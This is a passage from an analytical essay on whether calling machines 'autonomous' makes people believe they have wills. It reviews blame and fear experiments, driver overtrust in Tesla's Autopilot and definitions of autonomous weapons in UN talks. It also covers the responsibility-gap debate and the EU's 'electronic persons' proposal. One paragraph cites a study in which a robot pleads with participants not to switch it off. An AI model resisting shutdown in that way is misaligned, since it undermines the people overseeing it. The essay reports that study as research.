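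Many philosophers would call any agreement with those two statements a confusion, since philosophers consider it patently absurd to blame robots, as Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. A series of experiments nevertheless suggests that people sometimes do blame them. In the military experiment, which measured blame by those two statements alone, even the more sophisticated robot scored only 3.53, below the middle of the scale. On average, people leaned towards saying that it was not to blame for shooting the girl.

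If Johnson and Verdicchio are right about sociotechnical blindness, and "autonomous" makes people forget the humans behind a machine, then people should also blame those humans less when the label is there. Dawtry and Callan tested blame for a manager who was directly responsible for employees' safety. People blamed the manager about equally whether a "robot" or a "machine" had caused the injury, with a difference of 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. In the military experiment, the commanding officer's blame rating was 5.03 with the simple robot and 5.02 with the sophisticated one.

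Participants put some extra blame on the robot, but they didn't blame the humans any less, and the humans always received far more blame than the robot. This is good evidence against a strong form of sociotechnical blindness, except that the questionnaire named the manager and asked about him. People who are blind to the humans behind a machine might never have thought of a manager without being prompted. Researchers could check this by asking "Who or what was to blame?" and leaving an empty box for the answer.

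In Kim and Hinds's study, by contrast, participants did shift blame away from people. One likely reason is that they were assigning blame to themselves and to other participants. Someone who has made a mistake at work has a motive to blame the equipment, unlike a reader judging an imaginary factory manager. If so, the word "autonomous" is dangerous less because of what it leads the public to think than because the people involved can use it as an excuse.

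### When autonomy frightens people, and when it doesn't

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), published in the same year as Johnson and Verdicchio's paper, reports the experiment that seems to support them best. People in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Those who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

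Złotowski and colleagues presented the autonomous robots as able to disregard human commands and the others as able only to follow them, so the experiment varied much more than the word "autonomous". It showed that people feel threatened by a robot that may not obey. A dog owner would also worry more about a dog that can ignore commands, even without a theory about the dog's free will. Anyone who fears a loss of control would expect this result, whether or not they are confused about what autonomy means.

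The researchers also tested whether a sense of threat could explain people's hostility to robots and robotics research. Threats to jobs, resources and safety often explained more of the hostility than threats to human identity did. Someone can worry about jobs, resources or safety without thinking that robots resemble people at all.

*Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) described a robot that was autonomous but not disobedient. VIVA is a child-sized household robot with animated eyes. Half of the 163 German students in the study read that it was "very autonomous", moved about independently, planned activities and decided for itself when to go to its charging station. In a short story, this version noticed its tired owner nodding and suggested some music. The less autonomous version waited to be called by name and given an order.

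The students liked the autonomous robot more, rating it 5.18 out of 7 for likeability, against 4.76 for the other. They trusted it no less, and listed about as many negative thoughts (3.45 on average, against 3.64). Students who read about the autonomous version reported slightly more mixed feelings, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how comfortable each student was with technology.

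This is a weak test for three reasons. The autonomous robot in the story also had better manners, which may be why people liked it. The students hardly noticed the difference in autonomy. When asked whether VIVA was autonomous, they rated the two versions 4.55 and 4.18. And each group had only about 80 people, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as that of Dawtry and Callan's label on agency. Still, describing a robot as "very autonomous" doesn't always put people off. If the word alone regularly made people imagine a scheming machine, one would expect some sign of it here.

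Experiments with real robots can measure what people do as well as what they say. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young had a robot order people to continue a tedious task after they had indicated that they wanted to stop. About half of them continued. The researchers compared an autonomous robot with a remote-controlled one and found no effect of perceived autonomy on obedience. They thought the robot's perceived authority might matter more.

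### A mind can be eerie without being dangerous

For the confusion claim to connect the word "autonomous" with fear, people must also fear machines *because* they see a mind in them. There is some evidence that they do. Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler showed 92 people in virtual-reality headsets the same scene, in which two computer-generated figures make small talk. They gave each participant one of four explanations of who controlled the figures and where the conversation came from. According to Digital Trends, people felt uneasy when they faced relatively intelligent figures.

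The design is clean because what people saw and heard never changed. Grundke (2024) reports that other researchers had similar results, with people often finding robots, smart speakers and autonomous cars eerie when these seem to have humanlike mental abilities. Johnson and Verdicchio cited no experiments, but these would have been good ones to cite.

However, eeriness differs from the fear that the researchers set out to explain. People find wax figures eerie without expecting the figures to harm them. To link eeriness to fear of a machine that pursues its own interests, researchers would have to show that the people who felt uneasy also expected the figures to act against them.

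In three experiments, Swiderska and Kuester used written stories, pictures and short animations to compare how people see harmful and benevolent robots. People consistently credited the harmful robots with less of a mind than the benevolent ones. The researchers compare this with dehumanisation, in which people deny a full human mind to those they dislike. Someone who watches a robot do harm may therefore come to see it as a mere object, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the frightening machines were the ones that seemed most human.

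Cause and effect may sometimes be reversed. Dawtry and Callan cite earlier work in which people attributed more agency to robots that behaved unpredictably, presumably to make sense of what they saw. Someone who sees a machine do something alarming may decide afterwards that "it wanted to" because that explanation comes most easily. Removing the explanation would then not change what was alarming about the machine.

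Researchers can make a robot seem to have a will without using the word "autonomous". *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018) reports an experiment in which a robot begged some participants not to switch it off and said that it was scared. The researchers wrote these lines to give the impression of "a humanlike independent will". Hearing a robot say it is scared probably does more to persuade people that it has a will than any adjective in its advertising. Makers who want to avoid confusion should look at what they program their machines to say.

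### Cars whose drivers trust them too much

With cars, the more pressing problem has been that people are not afraid enough. The engineering body SAE International advises against the term "autonomous" in J3016, its standard that divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its reasons are close to Johnson and Verdicchio's. According to the standard, robotics researchers first used the word for systems able to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people then broadened its meaning until it meant little more than "automated". A car that relies on outside data is not self-sufficient. Lawyers also use "autonomy" to mean self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands.

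At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems. The institute told them the names of the systems but not the makers. For "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using "Autopilot", twice as many as for the other names.

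Some drivers will have recognised the name and remembered what they had heard about Teslas, so the name may not explain the whole difference. These drivers overestimated what the car could do, but they did not think it had interests of its own. People learn something about a machine's ability from a word such as "autopilot" or "autonomous", and they can overestimate that ability without thinking about whether the machine has a will. Depending on the machine, this may make them careless enough to fall asleep in a car or frightened enough to want a weapon banned.

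Regulators have acted on the concern about carelessness. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the name "Autopilot" and the phrase "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state but gave it time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that it would not suspend the licence.

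In "The Mind in the Machine" (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested how people respond when they see a mind in a car. They put 100 participants in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others sat in a self-driving car that also had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless car that drove in exactly the same way, and they blamed Iris less after an accident that another driver had caused.

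This poses a problem for the confusion claim. The voice and the name made people more inclined to see a mind in the car, and this led them to trust it. Evidently people are comfortable with a mind that seems competent and well disposed towards them, as they are with a good taxi driver. A will frightens people when they suspect it is hostile, so Johnson and Verdicchio would also need to explain why the word "autonomous" should suggest hostility.

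Excessive trust also appears where the stakes are higher. In the second experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), people judged whether a target was a threat and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in 67.3 per cent of cases. Their first judgements were right 65.0 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent after the robot disagreed. They also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire missiles. More suspicion of the robot, whatever its basis, would have helped these people judge more accurately.

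### What people say they are afraid of

Surveys can show which fears are common if they measure each fear separately. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee's "Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence" (2017), an early example, used a nationally representative survey of 1,541 American adults and found that about 26 per cent had a heightened level of fear. But its measure combined fear of robots that make their own decisions with fear of robots that take people's jobs. A warehouse worker who expects to lose her job to a self-driving forklift could score high without thinking that the forklift wanted anything. People who scored high were also more likely to fear unemployment.

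Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, separated the fears. They surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024, and measured nine attitudes on scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the scales bear on whether people fear a machine's will:

| Scale | Sample statement | Average score | Does agreeing imply that a machine has a will? |
|---|---|---|---|
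| Sociotechnical blindness | "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." | 3.41 | No |
| Technoparanoia | "AI is being secretly used to monitor society." | 3.39 | No, the aims belong to people |
| Fear of machine revolt | "AI may one day act against human control." | 3.03 | Not necessarily |
| Fear of job loss | "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses." | 2.88 | No |

The average fear of revolt was almost exactly at the middle of the scale, slightly above fear of job loss and clearly below worry about surveillance. The answers were widely spread, so some people must have been very worried about a revolt and others hardly at all. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the fear exists. But someone could agree with the sample statement without believing that machines have a will, as Wiener could have in 1960.

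In Uğur and Dursun's survey, a high score on the "sociotechnical blindness" scale means that the respondent thinks *other people* overlook AI's consequences for society. The scale therefore doesn't measure what Johnson and Verdicchio meant by the term, and high scorers are probably less blind in their sense than low scorers.

Read correctly, the scale shows that people who thought others neglected the consequences of AI tended to be more anxious about AI in general (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match). So did people who suspected secret surveillance (0.46). Much of the anxiety in this sample therefore went along with worries about what people do with AI, which is what Johnson and Verdicchio think people should worry about.

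Uğur and Dursun also estimated how strongly each attitude predicted general anxiety when the others stayed constant. They left out fear of revolt, so we can't use the results to judge whether that fear matters more than the rest. Openness to learning about AI had a strong positive correlation with anxiety (0.61), but it predicted slightly less anxiety when the other attitudes stayed constant. This can happen when the predictors overlap heavily, but the researchers report that theirs hardly did. The simple correlations are safer to rely on until someone explains the reversal.

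In this survey, people who use AI were a little more anxious than non-users, with an average of 3.82 against 3.60. This is not much of an objection to Johnson and Verdicchio's view that ignorance of computers causes the fear, because using a chatbot does not teach anyone how it works. The result does suggest that familiarity alone won't make the fear go away.

None of these figures shows what causes what. Believing that machines have a will may make people afraid of them, fear may lead people to that belief, and generally anxious people may agree with any gloomy statement. Uğur and Dursun also surveyed each person only once. They recruited their 1,151 respondents through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the averages may not hold for a whole country.

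Questionnaires also suggest ideas to people, because a respondent who has never thought about a machine revolt still has to rate it. Stapels and Eyssel suggested no answers when they asked their students to list their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. Of the 576 negative remarks, 143 were about privacy and data security, 77 about technical trouble, and 31 about abuse such as hacking. Only 22 were about a physical or similar threat from the robot, a group that included "Danger of becoming autonomous". Far more remarks, 81, were about the students losing their *own* autonomy by coming to depend on the robot.

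Fear of the AI in the news, which is unlike a child-sized household robot, does not seem to be entirely about autonomy. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults, and 57 per cent rated the risks of AI for society as high. When Pew asked these people to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, from 27 per cent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. People can worry about this even if they believe that AI does exactly what its makers and users want.

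### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

An experiment on the word "autonomous" would need to give everyone the same full description of what a machine can do and who can stop it. One group would also read that the machine is "autonomous", a second would read no label, and a third could read that it is "automatic". People couldn't learn anything more about the machine's abilities from the label, so any difference in how the groups see it would come from what they associate with the word.

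The questions should present "it can control itself" and "it has interests of its own" as separate statements, since the experiments so far suggest that people accept the first much more readily. People should also be able to answer "only in a manner of speaking". Someone who says that her printer hates her usually doesn't believe it, and researchers can't tell this from a rating on a scale from 1 to 7 alone.

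Measuring both people's belief in the machine's will and their fear of it would not show which came first. To find out, researchers would have to change what people believe about the machine's will and see whether their fear changes. Half the participants could read a short, accurate explanation of how the software selects its actions, with no suggestion that this makes the machine safe. The other half could read an equally long text about how the factory builds the machine. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, the explanation should reduce fear, mainly among people who had thought the machine had interests.

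The same experiment should also test the rival explanation, that people are afraid of what the machine can do. In one version of the description, anyone nearby could stop the machine at once, while in another, stopping it would take an hour. If the hour's delay raised fear by a full point and explaining the software lowered it by a tenth of a point, most of the fear would have little to do with the word "autonomous."

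Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those in this field. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where d is the difference the researchers hope to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. This gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In Dawtry and Callan's experiments, the label shifted agency by about 0.3 points, and the standard deviation in their military experiment was about 1.1. That works out at roughly 215 people in each group, just to find the effect of the word on agency. Its effect on fear would probably be smaller, and finding out whether the explanation works better for some people than for others would take more participants again.

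It would also help to measure fear with something other than a rating scale. Researchers could ask people how close they would stand to the machine while it worked, or whether they would let it run overnight in their own kitchen, and then give some of them the chance to do so.

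## Autonomous weapons and their rival definitions

Participants in the experiments on the word "autonomous" could interpret it freely, but governments that want rules for autonomous weapons have to define it, because the definition determines which weapons the rules cover. For years, governments disagreed on the definition. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons by what they do without human intervention. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word for machines that understand what their commander wants.

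### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The United States told the UN that, under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. It is "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, reports the scholar Heather Roff's objection that both "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation.

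The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's critical functions. It considers a weapon autonomous if it does both without human intervention, however simple the weapon is. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target and fire is not autonomous. In 2021 the ICRC added that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC accepts that a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon by this standard.

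The British definition comes from a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose actions that would achieve what its commander wanted. People could predict its overall activity, though perhaps not its individual actions. The ministry called a machine that follows a set of rules "automated". According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, the American definition depended on the human operator's role, and the British one on whether the weapon was capable of human-level cognition.

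### A munition that hunts for radars

Some munitions, of which Israel's Harpy is the best known, search for air-defence radars. Before launch, the Harpy's operators load a list of radar signals, with details such as frequency and the interval between pulses, and give it an area to patrol. It flies there and circles, sometimes for hours, while its receiver picks up signals. When one matches an entry on the list, the munition dives at the transmitter and explodes. Nobody approves the strike, and the operators may not have known that the radar was there.

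This requires no machine learning. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. Johnson and Verdicchio would still count the munition as autonomous, like their share-trading program, because data that arrive at run time determine what it attacks. The official definitions give different answers, and two of them also depend on how the operator uses it:

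| Definition | What matters | Sent to search an area | Sent against one radar that the operator has picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Whether an operator selected the target | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | Whether the weapon selects and attacks without a human | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| UK, 2011 | Whether the weapon understands its commander's intent | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

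The munition fails the British test because it matches signals against a list without understanding why the commander wants the radar destroyed. If the goal were to clear a path for transport planes and the planes had already turned back, an officer who understood that goal might call off the attack, but the munition would still dive at the radar.

Under the American definition, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on another. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the UN talks, gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank, it can count as autonomous. An inspector could not tell which it was even by taking the missile apart, so a treaty based on this distinction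 would be hard to verify by inspecting weapons.

Even the distinction between the two missions is less clear than it appears in the table. Radar crews often switch off their transmitters when they suspect an attack. If the munition then moves on to another radar on its list, it has selected a target, even though its operator intended to make that choice.

### The British wording and the House of Lords

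In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the British definition as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and made an agreed definition harder to reach. It recommended that the government convene military and AI experts and bring the wording into line with other countries' definitions within eight months. In June the government replied that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change the definition.

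The wording also affected what British promises meant. The government had said that it did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them. If "autonomous" means able to understand a commander's intent, this ruled out only machines that nobody knew how to build, and Britain could have bought radar-hunting munitions without breaking its promise.

The ministry's definition fits poorly with the confusion claim. Johnson and Verdicchio expect people to become frightened when they take "autonomy" to mean human autonomy. The ministry required something close to human autonomy, and the effect was reassuring because no existing weapon came near it. Anyone who shares the ministry's idea of autonomy may worry too little about weapons that find and attack their targets by simpler means.

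British governments have since moved towards describing what a weapon does. In a June 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". What is appropriate would depend on the circumstances. A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, complained in December 2023 that the government still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and asked for one. The government declined in early 2024. But in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Britain "warmly" welcomed a report that defines these weapons by what they can do. Britain thereby accepted, for the UN talks, roughly the definition the first committee had wanted.

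### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge, made by the company STM. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described its use in 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government were pursuing the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

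Few people noticed until late May, when *New Scientist* reported that drones might have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets reported this as fact. A *New York Post* headline described a killer drone hunting down a human target "without being told to".

That headline is the kind of evidence that would support the confusion claim. The panel had written that people programmed the weapon to attack, and somebody had carried it to the battlefield and launched it. "Without being told to" leaves these people out and suggests that the drone had its own intentions. The phrase is a clear example of what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness. But a headline shows only what an editor thought would attract readers, and the *New Scientist* report was alarming even without that headline.

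It is unknown whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone on its own. The panel did not report that one had killed a person. It described what the weapons were programmed to do, but did not establish that a particular drone found its own target. Its phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest an operator at the controls. The panel also named convoys and soldiers together, so a drone may have been aimed at a truck. STM's chief executive later told *Nikkei* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. However, STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode, and it had a commercial reason to emphasise autonomy before the outcry and human control after it.

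Investigators could learn little from wreckage about whether a drone selected its own target, because a drone that an operator steered into a truck leaves the same debris as one that recognised the truck on its own. They would need the drone's stored data or a truthful account from the people who launched it. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

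Under the 2011 British definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it can understand intent. A Kargu-2 would therefore not have counted as autonomous even if better evidence had shown that it searched for a soldier in Libya, recognised him as a person and killed him with no operator in contact.

### What opponents are afraid of

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability for violations of the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concentrates on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and on weapons aimed at human beings. The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could be used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawfully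 attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

None of these fears requires a machine with a will. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, deny that machines can decide, choose or act, but they still describe a danger. In their example, security staff use an image-recognition program whose workings nobody can inspect, and it flags an unarmed man as a threat. A member of staff checks the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and nothing happens. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon, it may attack him before anyone checks. The weapon may also be out of radio range, so nobody can stop it.

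The objection about human judgement is the opposite of what we would expect if the confusion claim were true, because opponents complain that the machine has too little of what makes a person autonomous. A soldier can know that the law forbids him to shoot a man with his hands up, and can refuse an order to do it, but a weapon that matches shapes to a stored profile can do neither. Opponents see this as a reason to keep a person in charge of the attack.

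Some of the organisations' language could still confuse people. The ICRC wants warfare "governed by humans, not machines", and *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes AI that lets a weapon "make independent decisions". The term "killer robots" may bring a robot soldier to mind. Some people may support a ban because they imagine a machine that wants to kill. Only a survey could show how many, but the organisations' own arguments do not depend on machines wanting to kill.

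Some weapons are harder to make predictable than others. The radar munition's operators can't say which radar it will strike unless they know which ones will be transmitting, and more reconnaissance would help them find out. But more reconnaissance wouldn't show them what Wood and Rebera's recognition program has learned to classify as a weapon.

The harm this ignorance can cause also depends on the target. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, so a weapon programmed in the morning to attack it could kill civilians. A military radar is much less likely to become civilian in a few hours. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposals could therefore permit the radar munition but prohibit a drone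 that targets soldiers, although it considers both autonomous.

Johnson and Verdicchio were sympathetic to one warning about these weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The researchers argued that the weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The letter's signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

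Johnson and Verdicchio thought the letter made "much more sense" than fears of uncontrollable future AI, because the letter was about the wrong people getting hold of the weapons. This is a fair reading of the letter's Kalashnikov argument. A warlord who sends drones to kill members of one ethnic group is dangerous because the drones do exactly what he wants, and more predictable drones would be more useful to him.

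But the letter's phrase "beyond meaningful human control" points to a second problem, which can arise even when people use the weapon carefully. An officer who means to obey the law may launch a weapon that mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank. Holding people responsible for the launch, as Johnson and Verdicchio would, may make officers more cautious, but it doesn't help this officer learn how often the weapon makes such a mistake.

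### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Their group of experts adopted a report with an agreed description of the weapons on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

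According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), that text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. Sari (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, quotes a version by the group's chair that also covers "functionally integrated technological components". This matters because an army could put the recognition software in one drone and the explosives in another, so that only the two together would identify, select and engage a target.

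The adopted text omits the British requirement of understanding. Before its adoption, the chair explained how the group read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers intended it for. A system is still covered if people specify a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack. The radar munition's list is such a class. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had similarly included systems for which a human operator sets the target parameters.

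The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets that military personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. Governments may disagree about how to tell the two apart. "The tanks now crossing that bridge" sounds like a specific group, and "any tank in this valley" sounds like a class, but an operator could describe the same five tanks either way. The American missile raises another difficulty because it can find a tank for itself even when its operator has already picked one, and the chair emphasized capability.

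Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, also stated for the record that it regards the definition as descriptive and leaves room for future interpretations. It added that references to human control and judgement do not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The final version affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The month before, the ICRC had asked states to keep the requirements on predictability because it considered them essential to meaningful human control. The states agreed on what the weapons are, but they removed explicit references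 to one of the main reasons people fear them.

The member states met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had argued in September that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that they could make attacks less harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not prohibit them.

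Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "develop" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses this word because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the states have not committed to one. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

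## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and the defence that the AI acted alone

Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that nobody will be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Civilian machines that learn raise the same worry, because blaming the makers can seem unfair when a machine injures someone by doing something they did not program and could not foresee. Members of the European Parliament once suggested that the most advanced robots might bear the liability themselves, and a Canadian tribunal understood an airline to be making a similar argument about its chatbot.

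### A robot dog that learns to gallop

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. He takes control to require knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

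Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand.

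Matthias's best-known example is an imagined, advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can alter the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power because its feet rub less against the floor. While galloping round the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer was responsible, or the parents who switched the dog on, or nobody. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. He expected the gap to widen because he did not think people would give such machines up.

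### What the designers could have foreseen

Johnson and Verdicchio consider the gap a fallacy. They argue that because the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and a body that could gallop, the designers should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

They are right about this dog. Its designers didn't need to predict galloping to foresee that a machine moving around a family's floor might bump into a child, and they could have limited its speed. People often guard against a kind of harm without knowing how it will happen, as parents do when they put a gate across the stairs.

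But a designer could follow Johnson and Verdicchio's advice and still end up with an injured child. Suppose the dog can detect obstacles 50 centimetres ahead. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a dog walking at 0.25 metres per second stops within about 8 centimetres. At a gallop of 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 1.4 metres. The obstacle avoidance would pass every test at walking pace and fail as soon as the dog learned to run.

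The designers should also have tested the dog at the highest speed its motors allow. But after almost any accident, someone can name the instruction or test that would have prevented it. Whether the designers were at fault depends on what careful people would have thought of beforehand.

Sometimes a machine causes harm even though nobody left out an instruction that a careful person would have given. The New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability, described a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient even though the hospital and its staff have taken every precaution. Nobody could have foreseen the malfunction, and the robot did not have the fault when it left the factory.

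Johnson and Verdicchio's broader point, that releasing a dangerous machine is a human act, applies better to this case because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular injury. But it changes what "responsible" means, because people who knowingly expose others to a risk may owe compensation for the harm that results, even if they made no mistake.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without being at fault. Many countries already apply it to cars and to risks that the liable person cannot control, such as animals. The owner of a real dog may therefore have to pay for a bite he had no reason to expect, and the dog itself is not liable. Legislators could treat the owner or manufacturer of a robot dog in the same way.

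Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Legislators can settle who should pay by making a rule, and sometimes nobody deserves blame. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Learning machines may cause many more blameless accidents than people are used to, which would be a good reason to restrict some of these machines but not a reason to blame them.

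### From "purely technological" autonomy to a legal status

The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, on 16 February 2017. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". It added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature" and that its degree depends on how sophisticated the robot's interaction with its surroundings was designed to be.

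Taken literally, the first part of the definition excludes any robot with sensors, because its surroundings influence what it does. But the MEPs also listed sensors as one of the ways a smart robot acquires autonomy. They presumably meant independence from human control while the robot is running, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio mean by machine autonomy.

RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), an account of a seminar at Utrecht University, also notes that it is unclear what counts as taking a decision. One could say that even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, takes decisions.

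From their definition, the MEPs moved towards a legal conclusion:

1. The more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user.
2. Existing law covers cases where a person caused the robot's behaviour and could have foreseen and avoided the harm.
3. When a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules fail to identify who should pay.
4. So the robot's autonomy raises the question of whether the law needs a new category for it.

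The MEPs asked the Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last option was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The MEPs wrote that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. They also proposed that the more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be.

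The first step does not follow from the definition. Johnson and Verdicchio's share-trading program runs without human control, but it is still the tool of the person whose money it invests. The step would make sense for human autonomy. If a man lends his neighbour a hammer and the neighbour deliberately hits someone with it, the neighbour is responsible for the attack, because he is a person who could have decided otherwise. The lender is less responsible because the neighbour can take on that responsibility. A robot that is autonomous in a purely technological sense cannot, and Spiegel finds no evidence that any existing AI is autonomous in the sense of being responsible.

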